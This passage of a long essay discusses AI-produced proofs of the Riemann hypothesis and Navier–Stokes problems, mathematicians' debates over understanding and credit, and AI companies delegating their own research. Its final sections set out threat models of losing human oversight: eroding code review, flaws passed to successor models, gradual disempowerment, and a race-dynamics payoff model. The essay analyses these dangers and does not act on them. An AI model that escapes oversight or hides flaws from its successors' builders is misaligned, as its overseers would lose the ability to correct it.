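The theorem is still useful. Maier writes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without understanding the proof. People can rely on the theorem with less worry than on AlphaFold, because the proof covers every zero, including those unlike any that computers had examined.

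But most mathematicians had believed the hypothesis for decades, so certainty was not what they most wanted from a proof. Understanding AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a proof to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Maksym Radziwiłł, whom Alpöge thanks in his note, said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

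Radziwiłł was right about the 17 million lines as they stood in November, but they may still contain an answer. Rubinstein's 15 steps suggest that the argument has a structure people can describe, and Alpöge himself expected it to become much simpler quickly. No one understands the proof yet, but there is little reason to think that no human ever could.

By contrast, we don't yet know whether a proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, is correct. He released his manuscript on the same day as Alpöge's note, after working on it for almost 12 years without AI. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, it is 940 pages long and takes a completely different approach. Masullo described it as "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination". In a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis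 been solved?*, Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps. But a former supervisor is likely to be sympathetic, and Datta mentions gaps in the logic.

People could certify the conclusion of Alpöge's proof within a day, but they could not ask its author to explain every step. Nobody can certify Masullo's conclusion, though he can presumably explain his ideas and answer questions about them. If his argument works, mathematicians may learn more from it about why the hypothesis is true, even though they would no longer need it to establish the result. If it contains a mistake, as long manuscripts on famous problems usually do, some of its ideas may still be useful, unlike those in a formal proof that fails to compile and that no one understands.

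The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies. Its rules require suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The waiting period may be useful because it gives people time to find out whether they accept a proof because they understand it or because software has checked it.

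### Help from the machine that made it obscure

Other observers were more hopeful, because Claude wrote the 17 million lines but five days later had also written a version less than half a percent as long. Techno-Science suggests that an AI could first find a proof, however messy, and then tidy it up. Lean makes this unusually safe because its kernel can recheck the whole proof after each change, so an AI can try thousands of simplifications without anyone having to worry that one has broken the argument.

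This is more than the volunteers had managed with automatic pruning. It also may not depend on one company's model. ITHome quotes a commenter who said that when Anthropic's short version came out, he had completed about 70% of his own using an OpenAI model on a $100 subscription. Nobody seems to have checked his claim, and the last 30% may have been the hardest.

The evidence that AI can explain proofs is weaker than the evidence that it can edit them. Lean can confirm that the 76,000 lines prove the same theorem as the original, but not that an English paragraph identifies the key idea and describes it correctly. A fluent account may leave out a difficult step, and a reader who can't follow the code may not notice. When Zhou and Sengupta had Claude explain strange radio parts, they could test the explanation by changing the part and running a simulation. Mathematicians can similarly write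 an explained step in Lean and see whether the kernel accepts it, but this would show only that the step is correct, not that it is the reason the proof works.

If people need an AI every time they explain an AI's proof, they will have replaced one kind of dependence with another. Relying on an AI at first would be harmless if they could afterwards explain the proof to each other unaided, as students do with theorems they learned from a textbook. A mathematician could show this ability by presenting the whole argument at a blackboard and answering questions from people who had tried to find a flaw in it. Alpöge has said he intends to learn the argument, speak about it and write it up properly, and Tao has noted that there is at least a human author to consult.

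## What mathematicians say they stand to lose

Alpöge's proof came ten weeks into a dispute between mathematicians and AI companies. The mathematicians feared losing what people had gained by solving famous problems themselves, including understanding, training for students and a sense of achievement. Few of them doubted that machines could now solve such problems.

### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

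On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that formalising and verifying the proof took another 17 hours.

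A few hours earlier, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had published AI-assisted results on similar equations. According to The Straits Times, Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the problem when it heard about their research and had copied their unusual approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the company says it began using its model on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that summer. In June, Peter Woit's blog post *End of Civilization News* had argued that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on how their technologies compared, which would explain their sudden interest in obscure mathematics.

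OpenAI's 166-page paper gave little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the proof in Lean does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version is a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Mathematicians who study the paper may therefore be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

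On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, sorted into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the average published result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from a single prompt. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a line telling the model that even if a problem is open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

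The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had a proof in Lean. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others and that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the 42% figure and the same three withdrawals. OpenAI therefore revised or withdrew 17 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within a day. The share with errors could be much higher, because mathematicians had hardly begun to read them.

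Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers was astonished by a manuscript claiming that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, and said a person would have received "an instant Fields Medal" for it. Experts normally take months or years to review such a result, but Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis superseded this one in just over six weeks.

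### Problems as a means to understanding

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). More than 8,000 people had signed it by October. It argues that AI companies and mathematicians want different things, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, because people couldn't solve one without them. A company that uses the same problems to measure its model can collect solutions without anyone understanding more.

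*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), by the Fields Medallist William Thurston, is the best-known account of what mathematicians mean by understanding. He thought that asking how mathematicians prove theorems was less useful than asking how they advance human understanding of mathematics. One of his examples is the derivative from calculus. Students can think of it as the slope of a curve, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols, or what they would see by zooming in on the curve until it looks straight.

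The derivative of x² at x = 3 is 6, and there are several ways to understand this. The rule for differentiation turns x² into 2x, which is 6 when x is 3. A car that has travelled t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres per second when t is 3. If x grows by 0.01, from 3 to 3.01, x² grows by 0.0601, about six times as much. Someone who knows only the rule gets the right answer but may not recognise a derivative in a question about a braking car. In Thurston's view, mathematicians need several such ways of thinking about a subject, and they pick up many of them more easily in conversation than from a paper.

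A machine's proof may contain ideas of this kind, so the proxy has not failed completely. Alpöge, for example, found the starting point for his proof in a result OpenAI had published, where he recognised a method he already knew. A reader without that background might have learned only that the theorem was true.

### How students and ideas grow

According to the declaration, supervisors often choose a problem to develop a student's skills. Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, agrees with this part in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) and gives an example from his childhood. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two cubes is never a cube. He started with neighbouring cubes. The differences between 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ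 by 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always led to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n.

Gowers's attempt didn't prove the theorem, but when his teachers later reached difference sequences, he understood them much better for having discovered them himself. Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but this did no harm because Gowers didn't know about it. Students can therefore learn from a problem that a machine has already solved, provided they don't look up the answer. It is harder for doctoral students, who usually have to prove something new to earn their degree, because a model's proof may be published first.

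The declaration also describes how an idea spreads as mathematicians give talks about a solution, discuss it and simplify it until students can learn it from a textbook. The medallists write that ideas from AI "would never become fully alive" without people willing to do this.

Thurston had seen something similar happen without AI. Early in his career, he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and mathematicians were warning others away because "Thurston was cleaning it out", though many interesting questions were still open. Thurston attributed this partly to his papers, which outsiders found hard to get into, and partly to giving colleagues answers when they wanted understanding. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into teaching people how he thought, and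 more of them joined in.

His story is only one case, and he tells it himself, but it gives some support to the declaration's most dramatic claim, that mass-producing true or false statements "could destroy fertile ground". One fast solver drove people out of a field that still had plenty to offer. The story also suggests that the damage comes from solving problems without explaining the solutions, and that explaining them can prevent it.

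Fast solvers could also make mathematicians more secretive. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Terence Tao wrote that even a rumour about someone's research could now set off a massive AI effort to finish the problem first, according to Willison (2026). They may then stop telling each other about promising directions. They also lose a reason to publish if nobody credits them. When OpenAI presented ten results in August, experts complained that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported.

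### What the Leiden Declaration asked for

Many of these concerns were already in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which came out in June. Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, explains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026) that he helped to write it because he thought industry publicity, which the media repeated uncritically, was giving a distorted picture of what mathematicians are trying to do. The declaration asked mathematicians to protect the autonomy of their discipline and set out values that they "have a joint interest in preserving". One is that a proof should give the highest degree of certainty and also show why its conclusion is true.

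The Leiden Declaration appeared before most of the year's dramatic results and came out of a longer consultation than the medallists' declaration. Tao regretted that the medallists had not had time for a longer consultation, but they thought the matter was too urgent to wait. Peter Scholze, who endorsed the Leiden Declaration and later signed the medallists' declaration, wrote that mathematics "can only thrive in a community of human mathematicians".

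### Gowers and the people who like solving problems

Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but rejects the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, while others value problems mainly as a way to reach understanding. Many are somewhere in between, and Gowers thinks this variety has been good for mathematics. He does not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

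If he is right, mathematicians who love solving problems that nobody has solved before stand to lose more than the declaration suggests. People can still learn why a theorem is true by studying a machine's proof, but reading it doesn't replace the experience of being the first to solve the problem.

Gowers's group in Cambridge has been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without insights into how people do it, so the group has lost one of its main motivations, though Gowers still finds the question valuable. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free access to its models but has never paid him.

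### Does understanding change with the tools?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who does AI research at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. But what counts as understanding has changed before, as mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation and then to computer-assisted proofs. They also routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. Nguyen argues that building on a machine's verified proof adds to their tools. Interpreting such a proof may take a group of people, which could be useful because they would have to decide what is worth understanding.

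Nguyen compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific challenge with rich rewards. Today anyone can do it with GPS, and nobody mourns the lost challenge. He would regard it as a discovery in itself if these famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power.

Nguyen is right that mathematicians depend, usually reasonably, on theorems they haven't studied. But somebody has normally studied those theorems and can answer questions about them. The comparison with longitude also works best where people need the answer, as sailors needed to know where they were. Engineers designed aircraft with the Navier–Stokes equations for decades without knowing whether smooth solutions always exist, so much of the value of that problem lay in what people might learn by solving it. Nguyen's argument is much stronger for a result like the Riemann hypothesis,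 which thousands of other theorems assume.

### Whether mathematicians lived by these values

Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that the companies don't share the declaration's goals, but he doubts that mathematicians do either. Lior Pachter, a computational biologist, worked in Berkeley's mathematics department for 18 years. The declaration says that students and ideas are the profession's most precious resources and that mathematicians nurture them with great care. Pachter responds with two examples from the history of the field that includes the Navier–Stokes problem. Juliusz Schauder could not get a university post because of antisemitism. Many mathematicians abroad declined to help him after the Nazis came to power, and the Germans murdered him. When Karen Uhlenbeck looked for a job after her doctorate in 1968, she heard that people didn't hire women.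 In 2019, she became the first woman to win the Abel Prize, one of the highest awards in mathematics.

Students and ideas may still need care even if the profession has often failed to provide it, and these cases show how much harm neglect can do. But they also make it harder to defend existing institutions as guardians of human understanding, and they give outsiders a reason to ask who benefited from the old arrangements.

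M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply appeared next to Nguyen's, is more concerned with present incentives. Universities judge young mathematicians by their publication lists. Doğan finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for becoming very good at producing it. He wanted the medallists to use their prestige to change what the profession rewards, and thinks they wasted the chance.

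Mathematics may be unusually exposed to AI because mathematicians agree on which questions matter. Philosophers have no common list of important open questions, according to Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026), which compares mathematics to a closed guild. Mathematicians have several such lists, of which the Millennium problems are the most famous. These lists help mathematicians decide whom to admire, but they have also given AI companies a ready-made way to measure their success.

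### Litt's more hopeful view

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks mathematicians should be delighted if a problem costs no more to solve than a good dinner. They could then spend their time understanding the answer and asking what to do next. In his essay *The End of Mathematics*, which Monitor.hr's *Samo da se ne preračuna* summarises, he argues that nobody can stop people from pressing a button to prove a theorem, and that where a proof comes from matters less than whether people understand it. Zvonimir Šikić objects that Litt assumes the profession can adapt but doesn't show how.

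In March, Litt said he expected AI to be able to do high-quality research by itself within a few years, but that people working with AI would do even better. The World's *AI is rapidly changing math, and mathematicians are defining their role* (2026) notes that he had already revised an earlier, more sceptical forecast. The newer one may also be too favourable to people. In a trial described earlier, doctors with GPT-4 diagnosed cases much less accurately than GPT-4 did alone. But a mathematician who no longer improves on a machine's research can still learn from it, so Litt's main argument holds even if this forecast is wrong. It is harder to say who will pay people to learn what a machine already knows.

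### What mathematicians report feeling

Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at a press conference for the winners that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He felt "quite confident" that AI would very soon far surpass professional mathematicians at their current work. The reporter who interviewed him for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at that month's international congress in Philadelphia. The reporter was surprised by how many were optimistic about their own research, and a fair number seemed to expect AI to keep complementing human talent. These conversations took place before the Navier–Stokes announcement. By late October, the mood at a Royal Society meeting in London was a mix of excitement and nostalgia for the first months of the year, when people still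 led the way.

According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Alpöge called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis "a loss of a principal guiding light" for himself, though he also believed it was the start of something far greater. Scholze compares mathematical ideas to children that need years to grow. He doesn't want AI to educate his children, and he thinks about his mathematical ideas without it too. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who also signed the medallists' declaration, said that being airdropped onto the summit of Mount Everest is very different from climbing it.

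These are mostly famous people whom reporters sought out, so their views tell us little about the average mathematician. The signatures show that thousands share the declaration's concerns, but someone can sign it without having lost any confidence. To measure a change in self-image, researchers would have to survey a representative group repeatedly over the coming years, using the same questions.

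Mathematicians take pride in different things, so some may stand to lose more than others. A mathematician who values herself for solving problems nobody else can solve is in a position like Lee Sedol's before he lost to AlphaGo. Scholze's satisfaction in slowly developing an idea seems safer, at least while a university pays him to do it.

### The achievement gap

*Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, explains why a success can leave people dissatisfied. It describes achievement gaps, in which a machine does something valuable and no person clearly deserves the credit. These are the reverse of the responsibility gaps that philosophers of technology often discuss, in which a machine does harm and no person clearly deserves the blame. In Danaher and Nyholm's view, whether a result is a person's achievement depends on its value,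 how much that person contributed, and how much effort or sacrifice it took. They consider achievement an important part of meaningful work, so people whose work leaves less room for it lose something even if they keep their salaries.

By these standards, Alpöge achieved something, since he guided much of the work on his proof. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and the model he used "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". An employee who sends a problem to a model with a standard instruction to solve it has done much less. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model came up with some of the questions in the October release, because they were so specialised. If they are right, the person who sent the prompt may not have chosen the question. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

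The engineers deserve credit for building the model, which was difficult and valuable, but none of them needed to understand fluid equations or have an idea about them. And a few hundred engineers can't pass their sense of achievement on to the thousands of mathematicians who would otherwise have worked on these problems.

### Purpose when nobody needs the effort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this to its extreme in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines a world in which machines do everything people need done, and do it better. In a milder version, people lose their jobs but still have practical reasons to exercise, study and bring up their children. In the deeper version, those practical reasons to make an effort disappear too, because a drug could keep people fit and a technology that edits the brain could give them knowledge without study.

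Bostrom thinks people could still have good lives. They could enjoy themselves, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could set themselves goals that require their own effort, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. They could also have duties that only they can fulfil because of their ties to other people or to a tradition. For example, a friend who wants to hear you sing a song won't be satisfied with someone else's perfect recording.

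Mathematics fits these possibilities fairly well. Gowers at 11 was enjoying himself, and it didn't matter that someone else had found the result first. A mathematician could agree not to look at a machine's proof until she had found her own, and people at a seminar could prefer to hear an argument from a colleague. Understanding also has an advantage over most goals, because even if a machine proves a theorem, a mathematician still has to understand it herself, unless she has Bostrom's brain-editing technology.

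But a purpose of this kind doesn't pay a salary. Unlike Go professionals, mathematicians have almost no audience that wants to watch them work. Governments and universities support mathematical research partly because they expect useful results and teaching. They might keep paying mathematicians to teach but get the results from machines. The people Bostrom imagines don't need a salary, because machines provide for them whether they work or not. Mathematicians in 2026 still need one, and many of the younger ones don't have permanent jobs.

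### Can explaining a proof count for as much as finding it?

Mathematicians have long given more credit for finding a proof than for explaining one. In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem. Three teams then spent years filling in the details. Each wrote hundreds of pages, and their work helped convince other mathematicians that he was right. The prize committees offered the Fields Medal and the $1 million to Perelman alone, and he refused both.

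A person who explains a machine's proof doesn't have to share credit with a human discoverer. Natural scientists have always explained things they didn't create, and nobody thinks less of a biologist because she didn't invent the enzyme she explains. Explaining a thousand-page argument can also be difficult, valuable and one person's own work, so it could qualify as an achievement in Danaher and Nyholm's sense. Turing expected intellectuals to find plenty to do in trying to understand the machines' output.

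It is easier to judge who proved something first than who explained it best. Proofs are dated and can be checked in Lean. The value of an explanation becomes clear only over years, as others use its ideas, and a hiring committee choosing between two candidates next month can't wait that long. Doğan's complaint about counting papers also applies to explanations, since a department that counted those instead would soon have too many of them.

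AI could also take over the explaining. It already did much of the writing in the long accounts of Alpöge's proof. If models become better than people at this too, explaining will bring mathematicians no more standing than proving does. People would still have to understand the mathematics for themselves, but, like students reading a textbook, they wouldn't usually win prizes for it. For now, there still seems to be plenty for people to explain. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* cites the mathematician Melissa Lee, who said a senior colleague had tried to read OpenAI's manuscript on a problem he had long found especially interesting. It was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a referee.

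### Remedies that people are trying

In September, OpenAI helped set up an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The panel asked companies to publish results promptly, to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power used, and not to turn breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI followed some of this advice in October. It published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and the number of problems it had tried, but not the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland also wants to see the problems the model failed to solve, which would show what kinds of problems are hard for it.

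The advisory group said that people would need time after publication to understand the results and connect them with existing mathematics. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes to help with this, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), but it gave no dates. The Association for Human Mathematics, however, called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

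OpenAI made the clearest attempt to reward explanation on 26 October, when it announced more results. One is a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief that certain problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly. OpenAI asked an outside group, including the scientists who proposed the hypothesis, to examine and explain the result. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the company won't seek academic credit for its models' discoveries. The group's members get credit for what they write, and must also make sure that the earlier work behind the result is acknowledged.

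This gives experts a reason to do the work, but the company still decides which results are available to explain and whom to invite. OpenAI has given a 1,147-page proof of a third result, in physics, to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. The delay may prevent another embarrassing withdrawal, but it also keeps everyone else from studying the proof, although the advisory group had asked for prompt publication.

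Meta took a different approach, in which mathematicians used its Muse Spark model through an ordinary chat window and were co-authors of the resulting papers. In the week before OpenAI's October release, it said the model had helped them write six papers, which solved five open problems. Readers can ask the mathematicians whether they understand what they signed. If they do, they can explain the results themselves, and nobody has to organise an explanation afterwards. The drawback for a company is that this approach is slower, and six papers make a smaller impression than 722.

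Universities would have to make the changes that matter most to students, but so far the visible steps have come mainly from AI companies and their advisers. The medallists' declaration says the profession will need to adapt but proposes no change to doctoral training. Departments could accept a thesis that explains or greatly simplifies a machine's proof, and they could test the student at a blackboard without AI. They could also give beginners already solved problems and let them struggle for a few months before they see the answers. These changes would take more of supervisors' time than checking that a theorem is new. A student who spent her first year this way would have fewer publications than one who let a model write her papers, so departments would have to stop counting papers when they hire.

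## AI companies that delegate their own research, and the step to loss of control

Anthropic and OpenAI now have their current models do part of the research on their next ones. None of the systems in the earlier cases helped to build its successor. Thompson's tone detector could not help him evolve a better circuit, and AlphaFold doesn't design the next AlphaFold. If people stop following this research, a model could pass a flaw on to the models it helps to build, and the people who would have to correct it might not know about it.

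### How much of the research people delegate

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into Anthropic's shared software, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. This figure counts the merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research doubted an early version of that claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. Line counts don't show who had the ideas, since an engineer may make every important decision about a program and leave only the typing to Claude.

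In September, Anthropic published a figure that comes closer to measuring invention. It said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate what Claude contributes.

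OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI wants to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

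In April, Anthropic delegated an open problem in AI safety to a group of Claude agents: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant doing as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The problem also had an unusually clear score, as Koza's lenses and filters did.

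Claude has a weaker record at deciding what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

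### What the newer figures show

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though the true factor could be between 1.3 and 3. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and, as its best guess, attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help.

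| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Research led by Claude, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Employees' output with AI compared with none, March 2026 | About 4 times | Median estimate of 130 employees |
| The same with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times | Employees in informal polls |
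| Pace of improvement in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's data |

The employees' estimates are much higher than METR's figure for the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the estimates as very weak evidence, partly because people answered the polls with little thought. An employee could also be 12 times faster at her own tasks without the company progressing 12 times faster, if everyone then has to wait for computing time or for a decision about which idea to pursue.

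METR's interviews suggest that people still run the research. Anthropic's staff said that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The companies have therefore only partly delegated invention, which is the first step toward the feared loss of control.

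### Whether people still follow the work

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read it all with the same care. Anthropic acknowledges that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change before it is merged.

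Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer is an improvement. But it can't replace people who understand the code, because Claude may overlook the same kinds of mistakes when reviewing code that it makes when writing it.

People can trust a program without reading every line. Porting a program means rewriting it for another language or system without changing what it does, as Jarred Sumner did with AI for Bun, his tool for running JavaScript. Programmers can check much of a port by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. These tests miss whatever nobody thought to test, and a programmer who has only seen them pass may be unable to repair the new code by hand. New research is harder to check this way because there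 is no old version to compare it with.

Anthropic published, with permission, remarks from some employees which suggest that they are already losing track of their work. One had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", and that on good days it feels as if "nothing I do matters". This person describes both a weaker self-image and reliance on results they can't follow. Because Anthropic chose the quotations, we can't infer from them how common such feelings are.

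Even research on how much AI speeds up research now relies on AI. Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. His calculation starts from an eightfold increase in code and assumes that the quality of each line has not changed. Kwa (2026) adds that colleagues disagree with him and that only Claude checked his mathematics. Models' written reasoning has also become a less reliable guide to how they work.

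### From dependence to loss of control

The classic argument that dependence leads to loss of control comes from Theodore Kaczynski. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy condemned Kaczynski's murders but saw some merit in this passage. Its reasoning goes as follows:

1. Machines become better than people at making decisions, and society becomes more complicated.
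2. People let machines make more decisions because the results are better.
3. The decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make sensibly.
4. People can no longer switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

Kaczynski did not assume that machines would seize power or that people would deliberately give it to them. Each decision to delegate can be sensible. In the earlier example, a machine and an unpractised checker together made far fewer errors than people alone.

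The fullest modern version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which claims that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, refuse orders or take their skills elsewhere. If AI does the work more cheaply, they lose this influence, even if they keep the right to vote. A rough comparison is a state funded by oil, which can ignore its citizens more easily than a state funded by their taxes.

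Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be enough to use one of these institutions to correct another, for example by passing laws to restrain companies. Companies that earn most of the money can influence elections and the news, and a country that restrains them may fall behind countries that don't. People could therefore lose their influence gradually, and perhaps permanently, without any machine rebelling.

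Both versions require people to keep delegating after they have noticed the danger. Kaczynski explains this by saying that machines make better decisions, but people often give up benefits they think are too risky. The argument is much stronger if each company or country would lose too much by stopping alone, even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. thezvi's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, on this pressure. He wrote that, whatever their original goal, "organizations converge to bringing it about faster".

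### Why two companies might both keep going

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause. They share a market worth 10 points. If they make the same choice, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and the other gets 1. Racing is also dangerous, and each company that races causes 2 points of expected harm to A and 2 to B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
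| A races | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 7 by racing and 5 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and −1 by pausing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. So they both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 5 if both paused. Persuading them that racing is dangerous doesn't help, because the payoffs in the table already include the danger to them.

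A company that races always gains 4 extra points from the market and loses 2 from the harm it does to itself, for a net gain of 2. The trap disappears if something turns this net gain into a loss.

| Change | A's gain from racing if B pauses | A's gain from racing if B races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | Both race |
| A company that races pays a fine of 3 | −1 | −1 | Both pause |
| A lone racer gets 6 points of the market instead of 9 | −1 | −1 | Both pause |
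| Each racer costs both companies 5 points in harm instead of 2 | −1 | −1 | Both pause |
| Customers punish a lone racer, which costs it 3 points | −1 | 2 | Each does what it expects the other to do |

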